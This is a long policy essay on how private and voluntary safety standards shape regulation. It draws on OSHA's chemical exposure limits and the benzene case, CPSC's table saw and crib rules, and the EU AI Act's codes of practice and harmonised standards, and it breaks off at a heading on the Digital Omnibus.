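Benzene is found in petrol and used to make many other chemicals. The association lowered its limit for benzene from 100 ppm in 1946 to 25 ppm in 1957. In 1969 ANSI issued a consensus standard of 10 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day, according to the Supreme Court opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (Cetient). OSHA adopted the 10 ppm limit in 1971 because section 6(a) required it to choose the more protective standard. In *Private Standards and the Benzene Case*, Coglianese and Scheffler (2022) point out errors in the Court's account of this standard, and they think these errors show how much judges and lawyers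 still have to learn about private standards.

By the late 1970s OSHA had concluded that benzene causes leukaemia and that nobody had shown any level of exposure to be safe. In 1978 it cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, the lowest level it considered feasible. The petroleum industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. No opinion won a majority, but lower courts have followed the leading one, which requires OSHA to show that workers face a "significant risk" at the existing limit before tightening it. The Court suggested that a one in 1,000 chance of death would count as significant and a one in a billion chance would not. OSHA had not estimated the risk at 10 ppm, and ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), a legal summary, describes the evidence of harm at that level as "sketchy at best".

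OSHA then estimated the risk, proposed the 1 ppm limit again in 1985 and issued it in September 1987. For the nine years between the two rules, the legal limit for benzene was ten times what OSHA had wanted.

Some of the missing evidence was in company files. Castleman and Ziem report that Dow found chromosome damage in workers exposed to less than 10 ppm of benzene, but withheld the findings during OSHA's 1977 hearings. The researcher resigned the next year to publish them. Chromosome damage does not prove that workers will develop leukaemia, so these findings might not have satisfied the Court. Dow's epidemiologists later counted four deaths from one type of leukaemia in a group of benzene workers, when they would have expected about one. The group's average exposure was 5.5 ppm, well within the limit OSHA had adopted in 1971. If companies had been required to disclose such studies, OSHA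 would have had a better chance of showing that the limit was too weak.

### The attempt to update hundreds of limits at once

OSHA knew it could not repeat the benzene process for every chemical. In 1988 it proposed a single rule based on the association's latest list, covering substances that had no federal limit or a looser one than the list's. The final rule, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits and added 164. It left 51 unchanged and raised one, according to OSHA (1993). The agency did not reconsider another 168 substances already in its tables.

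OSHA expected the rule to prevent an average of 683 deaths a year. It had surveyed 5,700 firms and reviewed more than 2,000 studies, but it had not estimated the risk from most of the chemicals individually. About 90 percent of the final limits were the same as the association's.

Many companies and unions supported the update, but some companies and unions challenged it in court. Industry groups argued that OSHA had covered too many substances in one rule and allowed too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, argued that the method produced limits that were too weak and objected that the rule did not require employers to measure workers' exposure. The challengers individually disputed only 23 of the 428 limits.

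In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all of OSHA's new limits, leaving workers with less protection even though unions had sued for more. The opinion (*American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, Justia) accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances in one rule and could draw on the association's advice. But OSHA had to explain, for each substance, why the old limit left a significant risk and why the affected industries could meet the new one. The judges conceded that OSHA's approach might have been "the only practical way" to make a much-needed revision, but told the agency to ask Congress for permission to use it. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court should have kept the limits nobody had challenged.

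OSHA tried again on a smaller scale in 1995. It narrowed a list of 60 substances to 20 and then to seven, but after several years of research it issued no new limits. For some of the seven, exposure had already fallen or companies had introduced controls voluntarily. For others, OSHA could not spare the staff and money for a full analysis.

OSHA says on its website that many of its limits are "outdated and inadequate". It has set new limits for only 16 substances since 1970, and it publishes a table comparing its legal limits with stricter ones from California, federal researchers and the association. Employers do not have to follow the stricter limits. However, a separate disclosure duty requires a chemical's safety data sheet to list both OSHA's limit and the association's, so workers can see when the legal limit is out of date.

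### Did the limits last because OSHA adopted them early?

The 1971 limits have lasted partly because OSHA is slow to change any rule. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months to issue, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and experts attributed the delays to added procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict judicial review. Slow rulemaking keeps strong standards in place as well as weak ones. The 1 ppm limits for benzene and vinyl chloride, which OSHA adopted through the full procedure, are also still in force.

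The 1992 ruling restored the old limits for 212 substances and left 164 with none. If early limits had been the main obstacle to new ones, OSHA should have found it easier to regulate the 164. But it has adopted so few limits since then that nearly all of the 164 must still have none. This suggests that the burden of making rules mattered more than OSHA's early adoption of some limits.

Early adoption probably made revision harder. Under the benzene ruling, OSHA had to prove a significant risk at 10 ppm because that was the existing limit. If there had been no limit and some workers had been breathing 40 ppm, OSHA could have relied on the much stronger evidence of harm at that level, though it would still have had to justify choosing 1 ppm over 10. Most of the 1971 limits also came without any duty to measure exposure or monitor workers' health, which could have provided evidence for revising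 the limits.

OSHA has found it easier to remove early standards than to tighten them. Section 6(a) also brought in many detailed safety rules, and critics ridiculed the most trivial. In 1978 OSHA revoked about 900 of its rules as unnecessary. It had to use the section 6(b) procedure for this too, but few people had a reason to sue, because employers were glad to lose the rules and workers lost little protection. Tightening a chemical limit imposes costs on employers, who can challenge the evidence in court. An early standard may therefore last longest when it is too weak, because the employers who would pay for a stronger one can delay it.

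Employers have not always defended the old limits. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business group, supported updating them in 2011, and many large companies use stricter internal limits. When OSHA met industry and union representatives in 1996, almost all of them agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan. The 1971 limits remain in force despite this broad agreement.

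### Whether a weak limit was better than none

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 rules for individual substances under the full procedure. At that rate, it would have needed nearly 300 years to cover the roughly 400 chemicals on the 1968 list. Without section 6(a), most of those chemicals would probably have had no federal limit for decades. Even Castleman and Ziem, who wanted to replace the association's limits, accepted them as a possible "stopgap measure" for chemicals that government researchers had not assessed.

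OSHA says that most of the early limits address the immediate effects of exposure and do not reflect newer research on long-term illness. They would have helped to prevent poisoning but might have done little to prevent cancer. The limit for vinyl chloride was 500 ppm, and three years later industry proved able to meet a limit of 1 ppm. OSHA chose to revise the limits for chemicals with some of the strongest evidence of cancer, so the remaining limits are probably closer to safe levels than the ones it replaced.

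An early limit can also be stricter than later ones. In 1968, a day or two after DuPont sent reassuring data, the association's committee decided to raise its limits for two lead compounds used in petrol. OSHA kept the older, lower limits, and would have loosened them by adopting the association's current list in full.

The Act's main weakness was that it provided a fast way to adopt standards but no comparable way to revise them. EPA officials told GAO that having to review air pollution standards regularly had helped them keep working on those standards. OSHA has no such duty. Deadlines may also help. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards that GAO studied, and these nine took an average of four years and seven months. However, Congress also exempted at least three of them from some procedures, so the deadlines may not fully explain the speed.

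Some experts told GAO that Congress should let OSHA update groups of old health limits together, using current consensus standards as evidence. This would be much faster than analysing each chemical separately. But OSHA would again rely on private committees, so the new limits would be only as protective as those committees made them.

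## Table saws and cribs: voluntary standards in place of binding rules

Congress ordered OSHA to turn private standards into law quickly. In 1981 it required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, to do almost the opposite and leave an industry's standard voluntary if it is good enough. Here firms avoid a binding rule rather than a disclosure duty, but they have the same reason to want a standard that costs little to meet in place early. In 2008 Congress reversed the instruction for infant products, so CPSC has worked under both instructions.

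### The 1981 reliance rule

The U.S. Code (2013) requires CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own when following the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to comply substantially. To issue a rule where an industry already uses a voluntary standard, CPSC must therefore find that one of these conditions isn't met. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome rule would be adequate.

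The Act also lets an industry respond to a threatened rule. When CPSC opens a rulemaking, it can invite anyone to submit an existing standard or a plan to write one. If the agency finds a submitted standard adequate and expects firms to follow it, it must end the rulemaking. The standard has to exist by then, but under section 9 it counts as existing once the private body has given final approval, even if it takes effect later.

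Suppose a type of heater burns 100 people a year and each burn costs society $1 million. CPSC proposes a rule that would prevent 90 burns and cost the makers $60 million a year. The makers had little reason to spend anything before the proposal, but now they adopt a voluntary standard that prevents 50 burns and costs $30 million a year. If CPSC considers that standard adequate, it must drop the rule, and the makers spend $30 million a year less than they would have under the rule.

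Even if CPSC considers the standard inadequate, the rule becomes harder to justify. Its net benefit was $30 million a year, but it would now prevent only 40 more burns at an added cost of $30 million, for a net benefit of $10 million. A modest error in the injury data could eliminate that benefit. CPSC also needs evidence that the new standard has failed, which may take years to collect because people keep using old heaters.

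This gives legal force to the forestalling of regulation described earlier. But it also gives the public some protection without waiting for a rulemaking, and lets CPSC save its small staff for other hazards. In November 2026, CPSC (2026) and the standards body ASTM International jointly announced a stronger voluntary standard for pool ladders. Relying on private committees works better if the agency has some influence over them, and in 2012 GAO recommended that CPSC consider a more active role in writing voluntary standards.

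### Table saws, 2003 to 2017

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface. In 2015 these blades sent an estimated 30,800 Americans to emergency departments, including 4,700 with amputations, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017). In April 2003 Stephen Gass and other members of SawStop, a company with a system for stopping the blade, had petitioned CPSC to require such protection.

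In SawStop's system, the blade carries a small electrical signal, which changes when a person touches the metal. A spring then forces an aluminium block into the blade, which stops and drops below the table, usually within five milliseconds. The owner has to replace the brake cartridge and sometimes the blade.

The industry already had a voluntary standard, which Underwriters Laboratories (UL) first published in 1971. It required a one-piece guard over the blade. In 2005 UL added a riving knife, a curved plate that keeps the cut wood from pinching the blade and being thrown at the operator, but gave models it had already certified until 2014 to comply. In 2007 it added a modular guard, made of separate pieces and designed by a joint venture of the leading saw makers. That requirement took effect in January 2010, although makers were selling the new guards widely by 2008.

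Neither revision required the blade to stop on contact. Both followed the petition, which is consistent with the threat of a rule having prompted them but doesn't prove it. The modular guard was also an improvement, because it let users see the blade better and was easier to remove and refit.

CPSC began a rulemaking in 2011, and UL started work on a stricter standard the same year. UL found that cuts deeper than about 4 mm begin to cause serious injury to a finger. It therefore proposed a test in which a probe imitating a finger moves into the spinning blade at one metre a second, and the saw passes if the cut is no deeper than 4 mm. The proposal lost by 14 votes to 7 in 2015, and a revised version lost by 12 to 5 in 2016. The saw industry opposed requiring the technology and said that the test needed more work. In 2017 UL published a test method anyway, as a recommended practice.

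The committee therefore had a measurable limit available, but the voters kept it out of the standard. In May 2017 CPSC voted three to two to propose making a similar limit binding. It set the maximum cut at 3.5 mm because its probe had no outer layer of skin. The SawStop and Bosch saws it tested cut the probe by 1.5 to 2.8 mm.

### Injuries before and after the new guard

CPSC estimates injuries from records at about 100 hospitals. The table's first two rows come from the agency's 2017 proposal, and the others come from the 2023 revision, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*.

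| Year | Blade injuries treated in emergency departments | Injuries per 10,000 saws in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 36,300 | 43.8 |
| 2009 | 33,000 | 37.8 |
| 2010 | 30,100 | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 37.2 |
| 2020 | 34,600 | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 29.9 |

Estimated table saw injuries averaged about 34,000 a year from 2004 to 2009 and 30,000 a year from 2010 to 2015. Each yearly estimate could be off by 5,000 or more, and CPSC found no discernible change between the two periods. The years after 2010 are more informative because saws with modular guards were steadily replacing older ones. If the guards worked well, injuries per saw should have fallen steadily, but they didn't fall between 2010 and 2020. They dropped in 2021, but that is only one year, and the drop partly reflects a jump in the estimated number of saws from 8.8 million to 10 million.

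One explanation is that people take the guards off. The CPSC commissioned a survey of 200 owners of saws with modular guards, though the sample was not random. Eighty percent said some cuts required removing the guard, and 14 percent said they never used it.

The Power Tool Institute, the makers' trade group, countered with CPSC's own study of injuries in 2017, according to Product Safety Letter (2019). That year, 57.4 percent of saws in use had the new guard, but only 12.2 percent of the injuries happened on those saws. CPSC calculated that the risk was 7.19 times higher on saws without the guard.

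CPSC replied that the study covered a single year and that the type of guard was unknown in about a fifth of cases. People who bought newer saws might also have been more careful. The study is hard to reconcile with the long-term figures. If the guards cut the risk sevenfold and more than half of all saws had them, injuries per saw should have fallen by about half, but they fell much less.

### Cost and patents

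In 2023 CPSC estimated the rule's net benefits at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, assuming that the modular guards had done little to prevent injuries. It acknowledged that if the guards worked as well as the 2017 study suggested, the rule's costs might slightly exceed its benefits. About 69 percent of the injury costs were for pain and suffering, which CPSC estimated from jury awards.

CPSC expected its proposed rule to more than double the price of the cheapest saws, to $400 or more. By its high estimate, sales of bench saws, the small portable type, would fall by 57 percent. Some people would keep using an old saw or turn to a more dangerous tool. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, warned in its *Advocacy Comments on Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) that most if not all small makers would leave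 the market. Only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported regulation. Many of the opponents were woodworkers who wanted to choose for themselves, including some who owned a SawStop.

The patent objection was also serious, because SawStop, which had asked for the rule, owned patents on the main way to comply with it. In 2015 SawStop filed a complaint against Bosch, the only other company selling a comparable saw in the United States, and in January 2017 the International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing it. CPSC cannot make a company license its patents. UL's policy requires assurances about licensing before it adopts a standard that depends on a patent, so the patents could have obstructed a stronger voluntary standard too.

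CPSC answered that its limit didn't prescribe a technology, that two of the patents had expired, and that makers would have three years to develop alternatives. A third company had devised a different system, though only for saws costing more than $25,000. In early 2024 SawStop promised to give up a key patent if the rule took effect. The promise weakened the objection but did not cover every patent SawStop held.

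SawStop had also sued the other makers in 2014, accusing them of conspiring to boycott its technology and to manipulate the safety standard. The trial judge, whom the Essential Patent Blog quotes, held that firms may advocate a standard that serves their own interests, and noted that SawStop had done the same. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the claim about the standard was not plausible but revived the boycott claim. SawStop lost the boycott claim in 2018 because it had sued too late. No one had shown that the saw makers packed a meeting, as the steel conduit makers had, and voting down a stricter standard is not illegal in itself.

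### Withdrawal, and a duty to report that never began

In August 2025 CPSC, under new leadership, announced it was dropping the saw rule. *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (CPSC, 2025) grouped the rule with other proposals the agency no longer intended to finish. CPSC later said it had prevented a "would-be table saw monopoly". Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules* expected more amputations. CPSC formally withdrew the rule on September 29, 2025, more than 22 years after the petition.

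CPSC concluded in both 2017 and 2023 that the voluntary standard was inadequate, so the reliance rule did not directly end the proposal. But having to prove this probably lengthened the process, and new leaders could then drop the unfinished rule with a short notice. CPSC was also slow, taking eight years after the petition to open a rulemaking.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) contains no finding that the modular guard is adequate. This matters because a standard can create a disclosure duty as well as replace one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, firms must report a product to CPSC if it fails a voluntary standard that the agency has relied on. CPSC relies on a standard only if it ends a rulemaking or withdraws a rule because it has explicitly determined that the standard is likely to reduce the risk adequately and that firms will substantially comply.

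If CPSC had dropped the saw rule because it was relying on UL's voluntary standard, makers would have had to report any guards they found did not meet that standard. Because CPSC gave other reasons, the makers avoided both the rule and this reporting duty. They must still report defects that could create a substantial hazard. The duty to report failures to meet a voluntary standard has always been narrow. When CPSC wrote the regulation in 1992, it listed only two standards it had relied on, one for chain saws and one for unvented gas heaters.

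Reports of noncompliance show whether firms follow a standard, but not whether the standard is good enough. By 2016 CPSC knew of 11 injuries on saws with modular guards, including four amputations. Those saws met the voluntary standard, so the duty to report noncompliance would not have covered them. The duty also gives firms another reason to prefer a lenient standard, because fewer products would fail it. An AI law that copied this design would need to require reports of harmful incidents even from developers that met the standard.

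### Cribs under the 2008 law

Congress took a different approach to infant products in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008. It named the relevant section after Danny Keysar, a toddler who died in 1998 when a recalled portable crib collapsed. The section, codified as *Standards and consumer registration of durable nursery products*, requires CPSC to assess the voluntary standards with consumer groups, manufacturers and independent engineers, and then issue binding rules through ordinary notice and comment.

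Each rule must be substantially the same as the voluntary standard, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. CPSC does not have to show first that the voluntary standard has failed, or make the cost findings that section 9 requires for other products. Congress required CPSC to start within a year and then issue rules for at least two types of product every six months.

Many cribs had a side that slid down so that a parent could reach the baby. If the hardware broke, the side could come loose and leave a gap in which an infant could suffocate. The CPSC linked detaching sides to at least 32 deaths between 2000 and 2010. Federal rules from the 1970s covered features such as the space between slats but allowed drop sides. ASTM's committee removed traditional drop sides from its voluntary standard in 2009, after a series of large recalls and when a binding rule was already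 on the way.

CPSC proposed its rule in July 2010 and published the final version on December 28, 2010. The rule took effect on June 28, 2011, less than three years after Congress passed the Act. From then on, nobody could make or sell a crib that did not meet the new standard, which ruled out traditional drop sides. Child care centres and hotels had until December 28, 2012 to replace the cribs they already used.

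Congress added automatic updating in August 2011. When a standards body revises a standard that CPSC has adopted, it notifies the agency, and the new version becomes binding after 180 days unless CPSC determines within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. The crib rule originally required the 2010 edition of ASTM's standard, and by 2020 it required the 2019 edition. With an ordinary incorporation by reference, the rule would have kept requiring the 2010 edition until CPSC amended it.

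Under automatic updating, if a committee loosens its standard and CPSC misses the 90-day deadline, the looser version becomes law. This is more likely when the agency is short of staff, and Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) describes more than a year of cuts and former employees' fears that the agency is weaker than ever. Automatic updating also has no effect if the committee never revises its standard.

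### Which legal features made the difference

The most important difference is whether a voluntary standard can prevent a binding rule. Under the 1981 provision it can, so firms have a reason to write one when a rule is approaching. Under the 2008 law, a binding rule follows anyway and must be at least as strict as the voluntary standard. Makers of infant products can still gain from a weak standard because it lowers that minimum, but they can't use one to avoid regulation.

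A minimum of this kind would not have been enough for table saws. If the 2008 law had covered them, CPSC would have had to make the modular guard compulsory, but the guard did not stop the blade. To require saws that stopped the blade, CPSC would also have needed its power under that law to go beyond the voluntary standard. It would have had to show only that stopping the blade would further reduce injuries, which its tests supported, so it could have spent less time arguing over whether the guards had worked. The drawback is weaker protection for buyers against expensive rules, and it was reasonable to worry about doubling the cost of the cheapest saws.

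The timetable probably mattered too. CPSC had to keep issuing rules for infant products, but no deadline required it to finish the saw rule before its leadership changed.

The law explains only part of the difference between the two outcomes. Cribs with fixed sides were already on sale at ordinary prices, and no company could use a patent to stop others from making them. The recalls had also made drop sides a liability for the firms that sold them. Crib makers therefore had much less to lose from a strict rule than saw makers did.

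## The EU AI Act: codes of practice, harmonised standards and delayed duties

EU lawmakers wrote firms' duties first, whereas CPSC usually starts from a standard that an industry has already written. The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, set out what firms must do and when, and left much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. The standards came late, which is partly why lawmakers postponed many of the duties in 2026.

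Under the Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products, mainly have to document their models and disclose information about them. Providers of high-risk AI systems must also meet safety requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or biometric identification (Annex III), or because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval, such as some medical devices (Annex I). Firms in both groups can gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards.

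### What a standard could end for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in 2026. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request. They must explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

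Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* contains the text of these duties.

The Act leaves open how much a firm must do to satisfy these duties. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail for firms that sign it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Firms that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, which explains how they manage systemic risk, and a model report, which applies the framework to a particular model. They give both to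 the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply "until a harmonised standard is published". Publication ends the Code's special status, but the duties in the Act remain. The table shows which disclosures depend on the Code and which on the Act.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Where the duty comes from | After a harmonised standard |
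|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Article 53 | Continues |
| Information on abilities and limits | Firms building on the model | Article 53 | Continues |
| Summary of training content | The public | Article 53 | Continues |
| Serious-incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Article 55 | Continues |
| Safety framework | AI Office | Code only | Could end |
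| Model report | AI Office | Code only | Could end |

Under a weak standard, the AI Office could therefore lose its two most useful documents on how developers manage severe risks. The public would lose less because it sees only summaries, which are not always published. The AI Office could still get technical documentation, which must include evaluation results, but only by requesting it.

A standard could also weaken the disclosure duties that remain. If it interpreted "without undue delay" as 90 days, firms would still have to report incidents, but a regulator might learn of a dangerous failure three months late and have difficulty penalising anyone for it. Technical documentation is better protected because an annex to the Act lists its minimum contents. Latham & Watkins note that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

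Article 53(4) is also unclear about standards that cover only some of a firm's duties. If the first harmonised standard for these models covered only summaries of training data, a literal reading would stop firms from relying on the Code for copyright as well, although no standard covered copyright. A court would probably read the clause one duty at a time, because the presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard does, but lawmakers could have avoided the doubt by saying so in the clause.

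Signatories have reason to want a standard because it might require fewer reports than the Code and would protect them better in law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, confirmed that codes do not give a presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, leaving it to publish an assessment of the code's adequacy.

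A firm that wants to file fewer reports can already refuse to sign the Code, but it must then show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". If there were a lenient standard, the firm could follow that instead and would not have to make that case.

For now, firms have no such standard to lobby over, because the Commission's request to the standards bodies covers only high-risk systems. A privately written one would not help them much, since a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has requested, reviewed and cited it. The Commission could therefore protect the Code's reports by naming them in any future request, so that a standard without them would fail its review.

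### Standards that replace an outside assessor

Providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition, normally need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may assess itself instead. If no standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.

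This works like a safe harbour, except that the firm avoids an inspection rather than a report. It gives biometric firms a reason to want standards early. For example, if an assessment costs €200,000, a firm that sells five systems saves €1 million if the standards exist before the duty starts, and more if they are also cheap to follow.

To avoid the assessor, though, the firm must show through standards that it meets all the safety requirements in one section of the Act, so a single weak standard would not be enough. These requirements include risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. If the Commission finds part of a standard inadequate, it can cite the standard with a restriction, and the firm then needs the assessor for that part. This is a better design than an all-or-nothing exemption because it brings back scrutiny where the standard is weak.

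Most other high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education, don't require an outside assessor. Following standards gives firms in these areas legal certainty, but doesn't save them an outside assessment because they would not have faced one anyway. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment has worked.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also follows AI standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the safety requirements.

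Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" as a substitute for harmonised standards if the standards bodies are late, do not deal adequately with fundamental rights, or do not deliver what it asked for. In principle this gives the standards bodies a reason to finish and to avoid a weak result, much like the penalty defaults Karkkainen described. Industry would usually prefer a text its own experts helped to write.

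The threat of common specifications under Article 41 works only if firms expect the European Commission to carry it out, and firms that gained from delay had little reason to expect that. In February 2026, with the standards already late, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its officials had said much the same to EU lawmakers, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*.

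### Why the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. On May 22, 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, the Commission formally asked for standards to support it. The request appears in the European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The committee missed the original deadline of April 30, 2025, and in 2025 the Commission issued an amended request, *Standardisation request AI Act*, to match the final Act.

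The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, unsuitable for the committee to adopt because its concept of risk and its aims differed from the Act's. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

The Commission's review of standards goes well beyond the US check on incorporation by reference, which is procedural. Under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21. They can't vote or draft, but they can warn a working group that its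 text would fail the review.

This supervision makes a weak standard less likely than under OSHA's unexamined 1971 limits, but it probably slows the work.

In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC took steps to speed up their work on AI standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that their technical board first postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In October the board approved small groups of experts already active in the committee to finish drafting delayed standards. It also allowed publication without the usual final vote by national members if a draft passes its public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment.

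If the vote is skipped, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Work on that version is supposed to begin immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

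The members had reason to worry. Under the European shortcut, the committee need not try to resolve objections before the standard is published, as it would under ANSI's rules. A serious gap spotted during the enquiry may therefore remain in the published standard, and firms could rely on that version for as long as the Commission left it in the Official Journal. The Commission's review is a safeguard, but it happens while officials are under pressure to have something ready.

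The committee has produced its first standard in support of the Act. The draft, prEN 18286, was due to go to public enquiry in late 2025, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on July 12, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission cited the standard, which has applied since October 14.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, and applies to providers in any sector. In the terms used earlier, it is a process standard, not a limit. The Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system, so the standard's form does not show that industry weakened it. ANEC, a European consumer group, expected the standard to strengthen safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI,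 according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC's experts helped to write the standard, so the group is likely to think well of it, but it represents consumers, who would lose from a weak one.

The quality management standard does not let biometric firms avoid an outside assessor, because quality management is a separate duty in the Act and self-assessment depends on standards for the safety requirements, which are still drafts. The risk-management draft went to enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry the same month, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, which forecasts publication in January 2027. For record-keeping, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts May 30, 2027. That draft went to enquiry more than 15 months later than scheduled.

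The number of published documents can overstate progress. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government factsheet, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which helps a firm show that a high-risk system is safe.

### Who writes the standards

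In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, reported that 55 percent of 143 JTC 21 members worked for companies or consultancies. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a web summary of news coverage, reports that CEN and CENELEC did not disclose who took part or answer the group's requests for a list. The group therefore had to identify members' employers without official records, and its count may contain errors.

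In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited different evidence, a questionnaire that a committee task group sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

Both findings could be right. A self-employed consultant might appear as a consultant in one count and as an independent in the other, and the committee's membership may have changed between the two. Some members may also have chosen not to answer the questionnaire. An official list of employers would settle much of the disagreement, but the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's identity or employer.

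Even an accurate count of experts would not measure influence very well. CEN and CENELEC adopt standards through their national members, so a company with four experts on a working group does not have four votes on the final text. Its experts can still shape the draft, especially in a small drafting group, and skipping the final vote makes drafting more important.

Civil society groups hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade unions about €366,000, for work on standards of all kinds. It acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length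 of the process.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply its expert-group rules to the committee, which include publishing members' employers and declarations of interest. The Commission replied that its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to let people with an interest take part, but a weaker reason to keep their employers secret. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

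The dispute ended in November 2026, when the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### Access to the text

The public has a stronger right to read a finished standard in the EU than in the US. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, decided on March 5, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

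The Commission says the ruling applies to a standard only once the Official Journal cites it, because that is when the standard becomes part of EU law. On that view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions fall outside the ruling. The Commission also says that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public also has a right to minutes and lists of participants.

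Anyone should therefore now be able to get the quality management standard from the Commission. But a campaigner who wanted to know which company had asked for a weaker clause would probably need a source inside the committee.

### The Digital Omnibus

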